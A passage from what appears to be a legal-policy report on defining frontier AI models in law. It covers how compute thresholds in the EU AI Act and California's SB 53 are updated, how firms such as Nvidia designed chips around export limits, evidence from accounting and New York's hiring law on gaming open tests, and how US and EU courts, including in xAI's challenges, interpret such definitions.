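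The government could thus change the threshold within months, but it took more than five years to replace the unit after its own auditors had rejected it. AI laws could face the same delay. Reasoning and distillation make training compute a less reliable measure of capability, in roughly the way that clusters made MTOPS a less reliable measure of computing power, and most update procedures in AI laws make it easier to adjust a threshold than to replace the measure.

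### Who can change an AI threshold

The European Commission has the strongest power to update a definition. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it can use delegated acts to amend the 10^25 threshold and add to the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capability. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without a vote. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

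The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the article mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because the same capability takes less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP.

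California's yearly review of SB 53 can only produce recommendations, and the first are due by 1 January 2027, a few weeks after Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models. Even if the legislature agreed at once, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 4.5 months, it would by then have fallen to about a sixth. The federal draft of June 2026 also provides for yearly recommendations, starting in 2028.

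A federal agency with power over the definition would normally have to follow notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, collects public comments and then issues a final rule. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports agencies' estimates that this takes between six months and more than four years. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 4.5 months, it falls 16-fold in 1.5 years and about 650-fold in 3.5. Van Arsdale and Frazier expect a small change to a definition to take less time than a whole new rule.

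An agency may skip some of these steps for "good cause". For decades, one agency set weekly limits on sales of farm produce without advance notice because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator might use this exception after a sudden breakthrough, but would find it harder to justify for a steady, predictable trend. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a faster procedure into the statute, such as letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

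Governments have almost never used their powers to adjust these thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. EU legislators amended the AI Act in July without changing the figure. The Commission did raise its lower-tier threshold from 10^22 to 10^23, but only while its guidelines were still a draft. South Korea's 2026 amendment to its decree and New York's rewritten definition both kept 10^26. In the United States, the Trump administration removed thresholds rather than adjusting them when it revoked Executive Order 14110 and dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that also used 10^26.

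The European Commission at least has better information than it did. It says its AI Office has been receiving information from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and gained enforcement powers over those providers on 2 August 2026. The office should therefore know the training compute of models for which Epoch AI can only estimate it.

Political pressure may push thresholds up more than down. Computer makers lobbied for higher MTOPS limits because each increase let them sell more machines, and nobody had a comparable commercial interest in lower ones. AI developers just above a threshold also have a commercial interest in raising it. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is an exception, but the company expects to be covered anyway.

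### Thresholds that update themselves

A legislature can also write a definition that updates without a later decision. Kumar and Manning examine thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. In their example, a regulator covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model that existed at the start of each three-month period. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. The regulator's workload would be much easier to predict, though the forecast intervals still range from 6 to 35 models a year.

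If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is the largest run, the relative threshold is 5 × 10^25, and the sample model falls just below it. Developers would know the threshold at the start of the period, so the test gives better notice than "the most advanced models". But someone has to know the size of the largest run, and a single company can raise the threshold for all the others.

A relative threshold also makes under-inclusion worse. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a capability that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of that year would take only 8.3 × 10^24 by the end. The compute needed for that capability would therefore fall from the full threshold to a thirtieth of it. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a relative and a fixed threshold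 depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. If it comes from both, a legislature could use a relative threshold for most duties and a fixed or falling one for tests of dangerous capabilities.

A statute could include the ageing formula so that its threshold falls automatically, but the legislature would have to choose d. If it chose eight months and the true figure was 4.5 months, the threshold would be 11 times too high after three years. The clause in SB 1047 that compared new models with the performance of a 2024 model avoided this choice but was less precise.

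Another option is to adopt a technical standard that experts maintain, such as a test of dangerous capabilities. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that in US law, an agency's regulation must name a particular version of the standard, so the agency has to make a new rule whenever the experts revise it. Congress, by contrast, can adopt future versions in advance. For example, its definition of "drug" relies partly on the United States Pharmacopoeia, which a private body updates. Adopting future versions in advance would suit benchmarks, but it would give a private body some control over the law's scope.

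Finally, a definition can expire on a set date to prompt the legislature to review it. But if the legislature does nothing, the duties lapse with the definition. The final SB 1047 avoided this risk by keeping its original thresholds in force until the state agency adopted new ones. Expiry also may not lead to a serious review. After the statute behind the supercomputer controls lapsed in 1994, presidents kept the rules in force for years under emergency powers.

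### Do standards age too?

An open standard such as "high-impact capabilities" avoids the first kind of ageing, because the comparison changes whenever a better model reaches the market, but it doesn't avoid the second. Suppose a 2026 model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. By 2029, it and a hundred others with the same ability may be far behind the most advanced models, but their help would be no less dangerous. The Commission could try to designate them one by one for their impact.

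The wording of a standard can also become outdated. The minimum parameter count in Executive Order 14110 fitted the leading models of 2023 but would exclude a small distilled model. The OECD had to revise even its broad definition of an AI system after four years, adding "content" to the list of outputs.

A standard that moves by itself can become harder to apply if nobody has settled how close to the leader a model must be. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale, and that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. If a regulator treated every model within 0.2 units of the best one as a match, a model that led the field on its release day would stop matching after:

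0.2 / 0.55 ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

With a margin of 0.55 units, the model would match the most advanced models for a year. The AI Act sets no margin, so the same model could count as one of the most advanced for four months or for a year, depending on how officials interpret "match".

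## Can developers game a definition?

A developer can stay outside a legal category by changing what it builds or by deciding that the category does not apply. A sharp line encourages companies to change the product. California's duties on a frontier model begin when its training passes 10^26 operations, so a single operation can trigger them, and a company can tell exactly how much it would have to change to avoid them. Under an open test such as the EU's "high-impact capabilities", a company cannot tell exactly where the category begins, so a cautious one has to stay well clear of it. But the company is the first to apply the test, and it benefits from concluding that its model falls outside the category.

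A company can read an open-ended legal test in its own favour without being dishonest. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments in which students read the same file about a motorcycle accident and predicted what a judge would award. Students playing the injured motorcyclist predicted a higher award than those playing the defendant, even though the experimenters paid them for accuracy. A developer judging whether its model matches the most advanced ones is in a similar position, and it also chooses which tests to run on the model.

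Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how companies use accounting law, call it "creative compliance" when a company obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) discusses the legal definition of a subsidiary as an example. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts. It defined a subsidiary mainly as a company in which the parent held more than half of the equity shares or controlled the board. Advisers designed companies that met neither test but that the parent effectively ran, which kept their debts out of the group's accounts. Parliament responded in 1989 with a broader definition that included an open test of "dominant influence".

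McBarnet and Whelan expected gaming to continue under open tests. Companies press officials to explain what a broad principle means, officials supply examples and figures, and advisers then work around those. Officials may also hesitate to enforce a vague principle against a company with good lawyers and a plausible reading. The first part of this process has already happened in the EU, where the European Commission's guidelines attach numbers to "significant generality" and, in the one-third test, to significant modification.

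People also disagree about whether creative compliance is wrong. The thesis *Reconceptualising corporate compliance* challenges the common view that it is a legitimate business strategy. A company that stays below a legal threshold can reply that the legislature chose that threshold.

### Chips built to fit the rule

The clearest case in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that reached two limits. One was a data-transfer rate between chips of 600 gigabytes a second, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records. The other was a performance score of 4,800. The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's A100, that gives:

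312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also transferred data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits. Exporters needed a licence to sell it to China, and officials would normally refuse one.

A month later, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800. It had the same performance score but transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it reached only one of the limits. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test". An analyst in the report thought the slower transfer rate was a real disadvantage in data centres that link thousands of chips. Nvidia later made a similar version of its H100, the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that designing these chips was legal.

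The Bureau changed the measure in October 2023 after learning that chips outside the rule had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the transfer rate, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a data-centre chip. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* confirms that the change covered both the A800 and the H800.

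The Bureau also restricted data-centre chips that scored at least 1,600 if their "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to do the work of one restricted chip. A chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so the rule covers it even though its score is half the main limit. For somewhat weaker chips, the Bureau required exporters to give notice before selling to China, and gave itself 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a full licence.

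The density test was meant to "preempt future workarounds", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) read the rule as telling chip designers not to bother making special versions for China. Nvidia designed three more, as Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported that December. One was the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres:

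148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The duty to give notice began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring at least 1,600. The H20 was 1.3% below the score threshold and 9% below the density threshold.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line", she would "control it the very next day". The government took 16 months to control Nvidia's H20. In April 2025 it told the company that exporting the H20 to China required a licence, as did exporting any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

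| Date | What the US government restricted | Nvidia's China chip |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s | A800: 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92, with notice for some weaker chips | H20: 2,368 and density of 2.9 |
| April 2025 | The H20 and chips matching its bandwidth | |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centres giving Chinese companies remote access above a total score of 12,000,000 | |

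In 2023, CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from cloud providers based elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts doing this after receiving the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

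Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total performance score above 12,000,000, counted across data centres that work as a unified whole. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

At 50% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about ten months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore seems low enough to prevent training at the American threshold but not at the European one. Operators with several sites will have to work out which sites count as linked, so this rule also contains a standard.

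Over four years, the Bureau shifted its controls from the speed of a chip's connections to its density, then to its bandwidth, and finally to who uses it remotely. It replaced the first measure in just over a year, far faster than it had replaced MTOPS, the older measure of computer speed. But each new limit on chips gave Nvidia's engineers a new specification to design to. Even the numerical limits left room for interpretation. Exporters complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operations", and the Bureau agreed that companies could calculate the score in different ways.

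### What accountants do

Research on accounting gives better evidence of how people respond to the two forms of law. For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002), Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley surveyed 253 auditors at one large firm. The auditors described 515 occasions when they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, that is, to make its profits look different from what the business justified. Where the accounting standard was precise, managers tended to structure transactions to meet its wording. Where it was imprecise, they tended to rely on judgements, such as how many customers would fail to pay.

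Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when a client had structured a transaction to satisfy a precise standard, or had made a favourable judgement that was hard to prove wrong under a vague one. This suggests that changing the form of a law changes how companies get round it. It does not show which form leads to more manipulation overall, since the auditors worked from memory and could report only the attempts they had noticed.

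Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis tested the question directly in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011). In two experiments, experienced financial executives decided how to report a lease for a company that would look better if the obligation stayed off its balance sheet. Some applied a standard with numerical cut-offs, like the American rule of the time, which counted a lease covering 75% of an asset's useful life as a purchase. Executives who applied a less precise standard were less likely to keep the obligation off the balance sheet.

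The second experiment linked this difference partly to the executives' worry that regulators or litigants would second-guess them. Because the researchers assigned the standards, their results are better evidence of cause and effect than the auditors' recollections. However, the executives were deciding about an imaginary lease, with no bonus or share price at stake.

Like a company applying an accounting standard, an AI developer applies the definition to itself and benefits more from one answer than the other. But a listed company has a yearly audit, a securities regulator and shareholders who can sue. A developer that decides its model is outside the AI Act's upper tier may have nobody checking that decision, so an open test would probably restrain it less than the experiments suggest. Lawyers can also rewrite a lease at little cost, whereas a developer that cuts its training compute usually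 gets a weaker model. Developers would therefore probably be less ready to design models to stay below a compute threshold than the accounting results suggest.

### Employers that judge for themselves

New York City uses an open-ended test, with very little review of how employers apply it. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify job applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation of this phrase, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions drawn from other evidence. An employer that gives equal weight to the score and an interview can therefore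 conclude that the law doesn't apply, and applicants have no way to check the weights.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%). The study does not count the other employers as violators, because employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that a missing report does not prove a violation. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless" and blamed the wide discretion it gives employers.

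In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's department had found one. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The press release, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

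The 17 possible violations suggest that not every employer with missing documents had lawfully decided that its tool was out of scope. But neither investigation shows why employers published nothing. Some may have read the test narrowly, while others may have ignored the law or never heard of it.

Frontier AI differs from the New York case because there are few leading developers and regulators know who they are. The two cases are more alike when a model falls below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold but might still match the most advanced models. The Commission takes the view that the provider of such a model has no duty to notify it, so a narrow reading would leave the Commission as uninformed as New York's inspectors.

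### Have AI developers done this?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer shaping a model to stay below a legal threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP shows that leading models can fall below California's threshold, but not that the threshold influenced their design. Using less computation also saves money, and the company has asked for a lower threshold.

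The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that developers don't do this. Few companies publish their training compute, and any discussion of motives would probably be in private documents.

Developers currently gain little from avoidance, which is the better reason for doubt. Nvidia risked losing a market, with about $400 million of sales at stake in a single quarter. A developer above California's threshold has to publish documents and report incidents, and SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. Few companies would weaken a flagship model to escape those requirements. They would have a much stronger reason to do so if a law let officials delay or block a training run.

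Regulators could look for signs of avoidance in the amount of compute used to train models. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that an unusually large number of companies stop at 49. A similar cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would be suspicious. The EU's AI Office could check for one because it can request compute figures from providers in the lower tier. But with only a few dozen models near the threshold, it would notice only a very obvious cluster.

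### Defences

Replacing compute with another metric would not remove the incentive to design around the threshold. Kaplan objects to OpenAI's perplexity proposal partly because he thinks perplexity is easy to game. Lawmakers have instead added provisions that make it harder to benefit from staying below a threshold.

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards its $500 million threshold, so a large group cannot escape the stricter duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that earns little. The statute defines an affiliate by control and sets no percentage of ownership, which avoids the weakness in the old British definition of a subsidiary. American export law has tried a percentage test. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended some restrictions to companies at least half-owned by businesses on its blacklist. *One Year Suspension of Expansion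 of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that extension for a year in November. Counting affiliates together works well for tests of company size, but it doesn't affect whether a model exceeds a compute threshold.

For models, the equivalent defence is to add up compute across every stage of training, as California and the EU both do. A developer then gains nothing by dividing one training run into several. The chip rules work similarly. CSET explains that the performance score covers all the chips on a circuit board together. But this defence is weaker if the definition leaves things out of the total. California does not mention compute used to generate training data, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models.

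An anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements that the drafters did not foresee. The one in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to get below the law's numerical thresholds. Neither the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models nor SB 53 contains a general anti-avoidance clause.

Such a clause would work better against legal arrangements than against engineering decisions. If a company divides one service between two subsidiaries just before a deadline, officials can ask what other purpose the division served. But a developer that uses less compute can always answer that it wanted to save money, and this will usually be true. A clause based only on results would remove the need to prove purpose, but every developer near the threshold would then need legal advice, including those that had never tried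 to avoid the definition.

Official designation needs no proof of intent. Because the European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, staying just under the threshold protects a developer less in the EU than in California. The American government's treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip shows both the strength and the weakness of designation. A single notice restricted a chip that had complied with every published limit, but it came after Nvidia had built up its inventory. Officials must also know that a product exists before they can designate it. They knew about the H20 because Nvidia sold it openly, whereas a developer can use a model internally for months.

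A legislature could reduce that difficulty by requiring developers to file a simple notice for models somewhat below the main threshold, as the 2023 chip rule did for weaker chips. California, for example, could ask for a one-page report on any model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which would include the sample model at 3.6 × 10^25. Developers might try to stay below the lower limit too, as Nvidia did with the H20. But they would have much less reason to, because they would avoid only a one-page report, whereas Nvidia avoided a notice that could have led officials to block a sale.

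## How do regulators and courts interpret these definitions?

If a regulator and a developer disagree about whether a law covers a model, a court decides. No court appears to have ruled yet on a compute threshold for AI or on the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Predictions therefore have to rely on general legal doctrine and on cases about electric motors, online shops and social networks.

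### American agencies after Loper Bright

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, US federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, they follow an agency's view only as far as it persuades them. An agency that has counted training compute the same way for years and published its reasons should therefore persuade a court more easily than one that changed its method shortly before a lawsuit.

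Agencies keep much more power where Congress has expressly told them to define a term. The court then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave proper reasons, but doesn't choose the definition. Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI thinks *Loper Bright* would probably not affect an agency's power under a statute with the same instruction.

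The Energy Policy and Conservation Act contains no such instruction for "small electric motors". It lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for them and defines them partly by frame size, with no limit on power. In 2010 the department issued a rule that covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled for the department under *Chevron* because it found the statute ambiguous on this point and the department's reading reasonable.

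Today the department could still argue that Congress implicitly gave it authority to define the term by telling it to write standards and tests. The Institute for Law & AI considers this less likely to succeed than the argument that won in 2011. If the argument failed, the judges would compare the two readings and pick the better one. The department could point out that Congress chose a test based on frame size and left power out, while the association could rely on the ordinary meaning of "small". The department might well win again, but no longer just because its reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright* also left earlier rulings in place, so the change mainly endangers new rules.

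This would be harder for an AI agency than for the Department of Energy. Suppose Congress imposed testing duties on "highly capable general models" and an agency decided that the phrase meant models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A judge looking for the best reading of "highly capable" would not find a number in it, and 3 × 10^25 would fit the words equally well. An agency that wants to use a number therefore needs Congress to instruct it to choose one.

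Agencies can still win when courts do not defer to them. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed the 2022 gun rule discussed earlier, which rewrote the definition of a "frame or receiver". The majority interpreted the statute independently and rejected the claim that the rule was invalid on its face. That case concerned objects that people already called guns, but the term "frontier model" has no comparable history of ordinary use, so judges would have less ordinary usage to rely on when interpreting it.

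### How much Congress can delegate

The nondelegation doctrine is one of two constitutional doctrines that limit how far Congress can leave the definition of "frontier model" to an agency. It bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate. In practice, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only in 1935. Some judges have wanted a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. But the Supreme Court majority kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund for telephone and internet access.

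The more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must give. It would probably need to give very little for a definition that determines who must publish a safety document, but more for one that determines who needs a licence before training a model.

The major questions doctrine seems the greater danger. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before courts will read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon emissions from power plants.

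*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after somebody invents a kind of AI that reaches cutting-edge performance with little computation. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had not clearly authorised so large an extension. The agency would then be able to raise or lower its compute threshold, but perhaps not to replace compute with another measure. The supercomputer controls needed a new measure and received it years late.

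Congress could reduce the risk with a clause such as this one:

> The Secretary shall define "frontier model", and shall revise the definition each year, by reference to training compute, tested capabilities or any other technical measure that better identifies models able to cause catastrophic harm.

The words "shall define" address *Loper Bright* by explicitly giving the agency authority to write the definition. The reference to catastrophic harm gives the agency a principle to follow, and the list shows that Congress expected the measure to change. Such a clause would also let one official decide which companies a major law covers. A legislature that distrusts the agency, for the reasons Schauer gave, might accept an outdated definition to keep that power for itself.

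The federal government already lets officials define advanced AI, though without imposing binding duties on developers. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, agencies test the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which ones are "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers choose whether to take part, and the order creates no licensing requirement. A company that disagrees with the director can decline to cooperate, so it has little reason to sue. If Congress attached penalties to the director's decision, all the arguments above would become relevant.

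### State laws and state courts

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court interpreted the federal statute on how courts review federal agencies, so the decision does not govern how state courts read state laws. The weight California's courts give an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, including how much technical knowledge the question requires. New York's courts defer more when interpreting a term requires specialised knowledge than when the dispute is only about what words mean. Counting the operations in a training run seems to require expertise, while whether "designed for" refers to the developer's intention seems to be a question for judges.

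Judicial deference to agencies may hardly matter under SB 53, because the Department of Technology can only make recommendations and the attorney general enforces the law by suing. A judge deciding whether a robotics model was trained on a "broad data set" would have no official definition of that phrase to defer to.

The three states with frontier laws could also interpret the same words differently, since a California ruling does not bind courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there would probably consider it. The number 10^26 itself leaves little to dispute, but until the states' highest courts agree on the wording, a developer with a borderline model can't assume that one calculation determines its status in all three.

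### When a definition is too vague to enforce

The US Constitution does not allow the government to punish people under a law so unclear that they must guess what it means. Lawyers call such a law void for vagueness. A court asks whether an ordinary person could tell what the law requires, and whether the law contains enough guidance to keep officials from enforcing it as they please. Judges are strictest with criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. They tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation with civil penalties, since companies can get legal advice and can often ask the regulator what a rule means.

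"More than 10^26 operations" easily passes this test. A developer may struggle to measure its total, but the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not when that fact is hard to prove. A dispute about whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data comes closer to vagueness, but a court would normally choose an interpretation and leave the threshold in force.

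The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 is harder to apply. The phrase "could reasonably be expected" is not a problem, because judges apply the word "reasonably" every day. But "similar or greater performance" is difficult to interpret, because the bill compared each model with one trained using 10^26 operations in 2024, and such a model may not exist.

Suppose experts estimate that such a model would have scored between 70 and 76 on the usual tests, and disagree about whether "similar" means within 5 points or within 2. The lowest possible cut-off is then:

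70 − 5 = 65

The highest is:

76 − 2 = 74

The bill would cover a model that scores 70 under the first reading and leave it out under the second.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court objected to combining an imaginary case with an uncertain degree of risk, and it distinguished laws that apply a loose standard to real events. The SB 1047 clause also combined an imaginary comparison with an uncertain degree of similarity. But *Johnson* concerned long prison sentences, whereas the bill would have regulated a few wealthy companies that measure their models constantly. The clause would probably have survived a challenge to it as a whole, because some models were obviously above or below any plausible cut-off. A developer whose model scored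 70 would have had a much better argument against applying the clause to that model.

### xAI's challenges in California and Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has pleaded vagueness against two state AI laws. Neither one uses a compute threshold. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued, and he rejected the vagueness argument as it then stood.

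The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the judge's reasoning. He found "high-level summary" unclear on its own, but the statute followed it with a precise list of topics. Although the list was not exhaustive, he thought this likely did not matter because courts had previously upheld laws with no list at all. xAI also objected that the statute left "dataset" undefined, but the judge observed that the company used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

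The same reasoning would make it hard to attack the phrase "foundation model" in SB 53, because AI companies use that term themselves. "Broad data set" is easier to attack, because the statute doesn't follow it with a list and the industry has no settled measure of breadth. However, the threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes nearly every model, and most of the rest are large general models that fit the phrase on any reading.

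xAI also raised a question of scope. It asked whether AB 2013 applied to systems that a developer licenses from somebody else or builds into its own. The judge declined to decide, because the company had not alleged that it had any such systems and was challenging the law only as it applied to itself. He left open the difference between "training" data and "development" data too, until the parties produced evidence about legislative intent and industry usage. A developer with doubts about SB 53 would meet the same obstacle. It could not ask a court in the abstract how much reinforcement learning counts as a "material modification". It would need a model whose status depended on the answer.

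A company would be able to sue before being fined. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge let xAI sue because it faced a credible risk of enforcement. xAI had published a brief disclosure and evidently did not intend to disclose more, and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it.

xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

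The appeals court has accepted a vagueness argument against another California technology law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided eight days after Judge Bernal's order, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld an order blocking parts of a statute on the design of online services for children. The blocked provisions restricted how companies could use children's data and "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users into choices. The panel found that these provisions did not clearly state what they prohibited. Civil regulation of large companies can therefore fail for vagueness. But those provisions left companies unsure which conduct to avoid, whereas a company unsure whether a scope definition covers it can comply as a precaution. The cost of doing so is modest while the duties consist mainly of publishing documents.

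xAI's challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 205, was about scope from the start. The law regulated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that the company called the law unconstitutionally vague because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination". xAI added that this invited arbitrary enforcement, since the attorney general alone enforced the law. The US Department of Justice intervened on the company's side, although the arguments described in McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* concern speech, equal treatment and the burden of compliance.

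The court never ruled on any of this. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge approved a joint request from xAI and the attorney general. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction, and xAI agreed not to seek the injunction until the state had finished its detailed rules. The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 189, on 14 May. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October and that a hearing on the new rules was due that month.

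The April order was an agreement to wait, not a finding that xAI was right, though some reports describe it as a court blocking the law. Colorado's legislators abandoned much of the contested text, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but they had been trying to amend the law since the previous year. The suit may have led them to act sooner, but it set no precedent about vague definitions.

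### How European courts read a definition

EU courts begin with a provision's wording, then look at its place in the wider law and its purpose. Lawyers call these literal, systematic and teleological interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on part of the voluntary code for model providers, applies all three. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a court should prefer a reading that gives the law practical effect.

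Literal reading is less decisive in the EU than in a country with one legal language, because the AI Act has 24 language versions with equal authority. The English text requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality". The German requires *erhebliche allgemeine Verwendbarkeit*, which is closer to "considerable general usability". A model might have broad knowledge but be awkward to use for more than one purpose, so the two phrases could produce different results. When versions differ, the Court of Justice relies more on context and purpose.

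The methods can conflict over whether the provider of the efficient 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, discussed earlier, must notify the Commission. The wording of Article 52(1) favours notification. However, a recital connects the two-week period to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", which suggests that only models above 10^25 FLOP require notification. The Act's purpose also favours notification, because the Commission can't supervise a dangerous model it doesn't know about.

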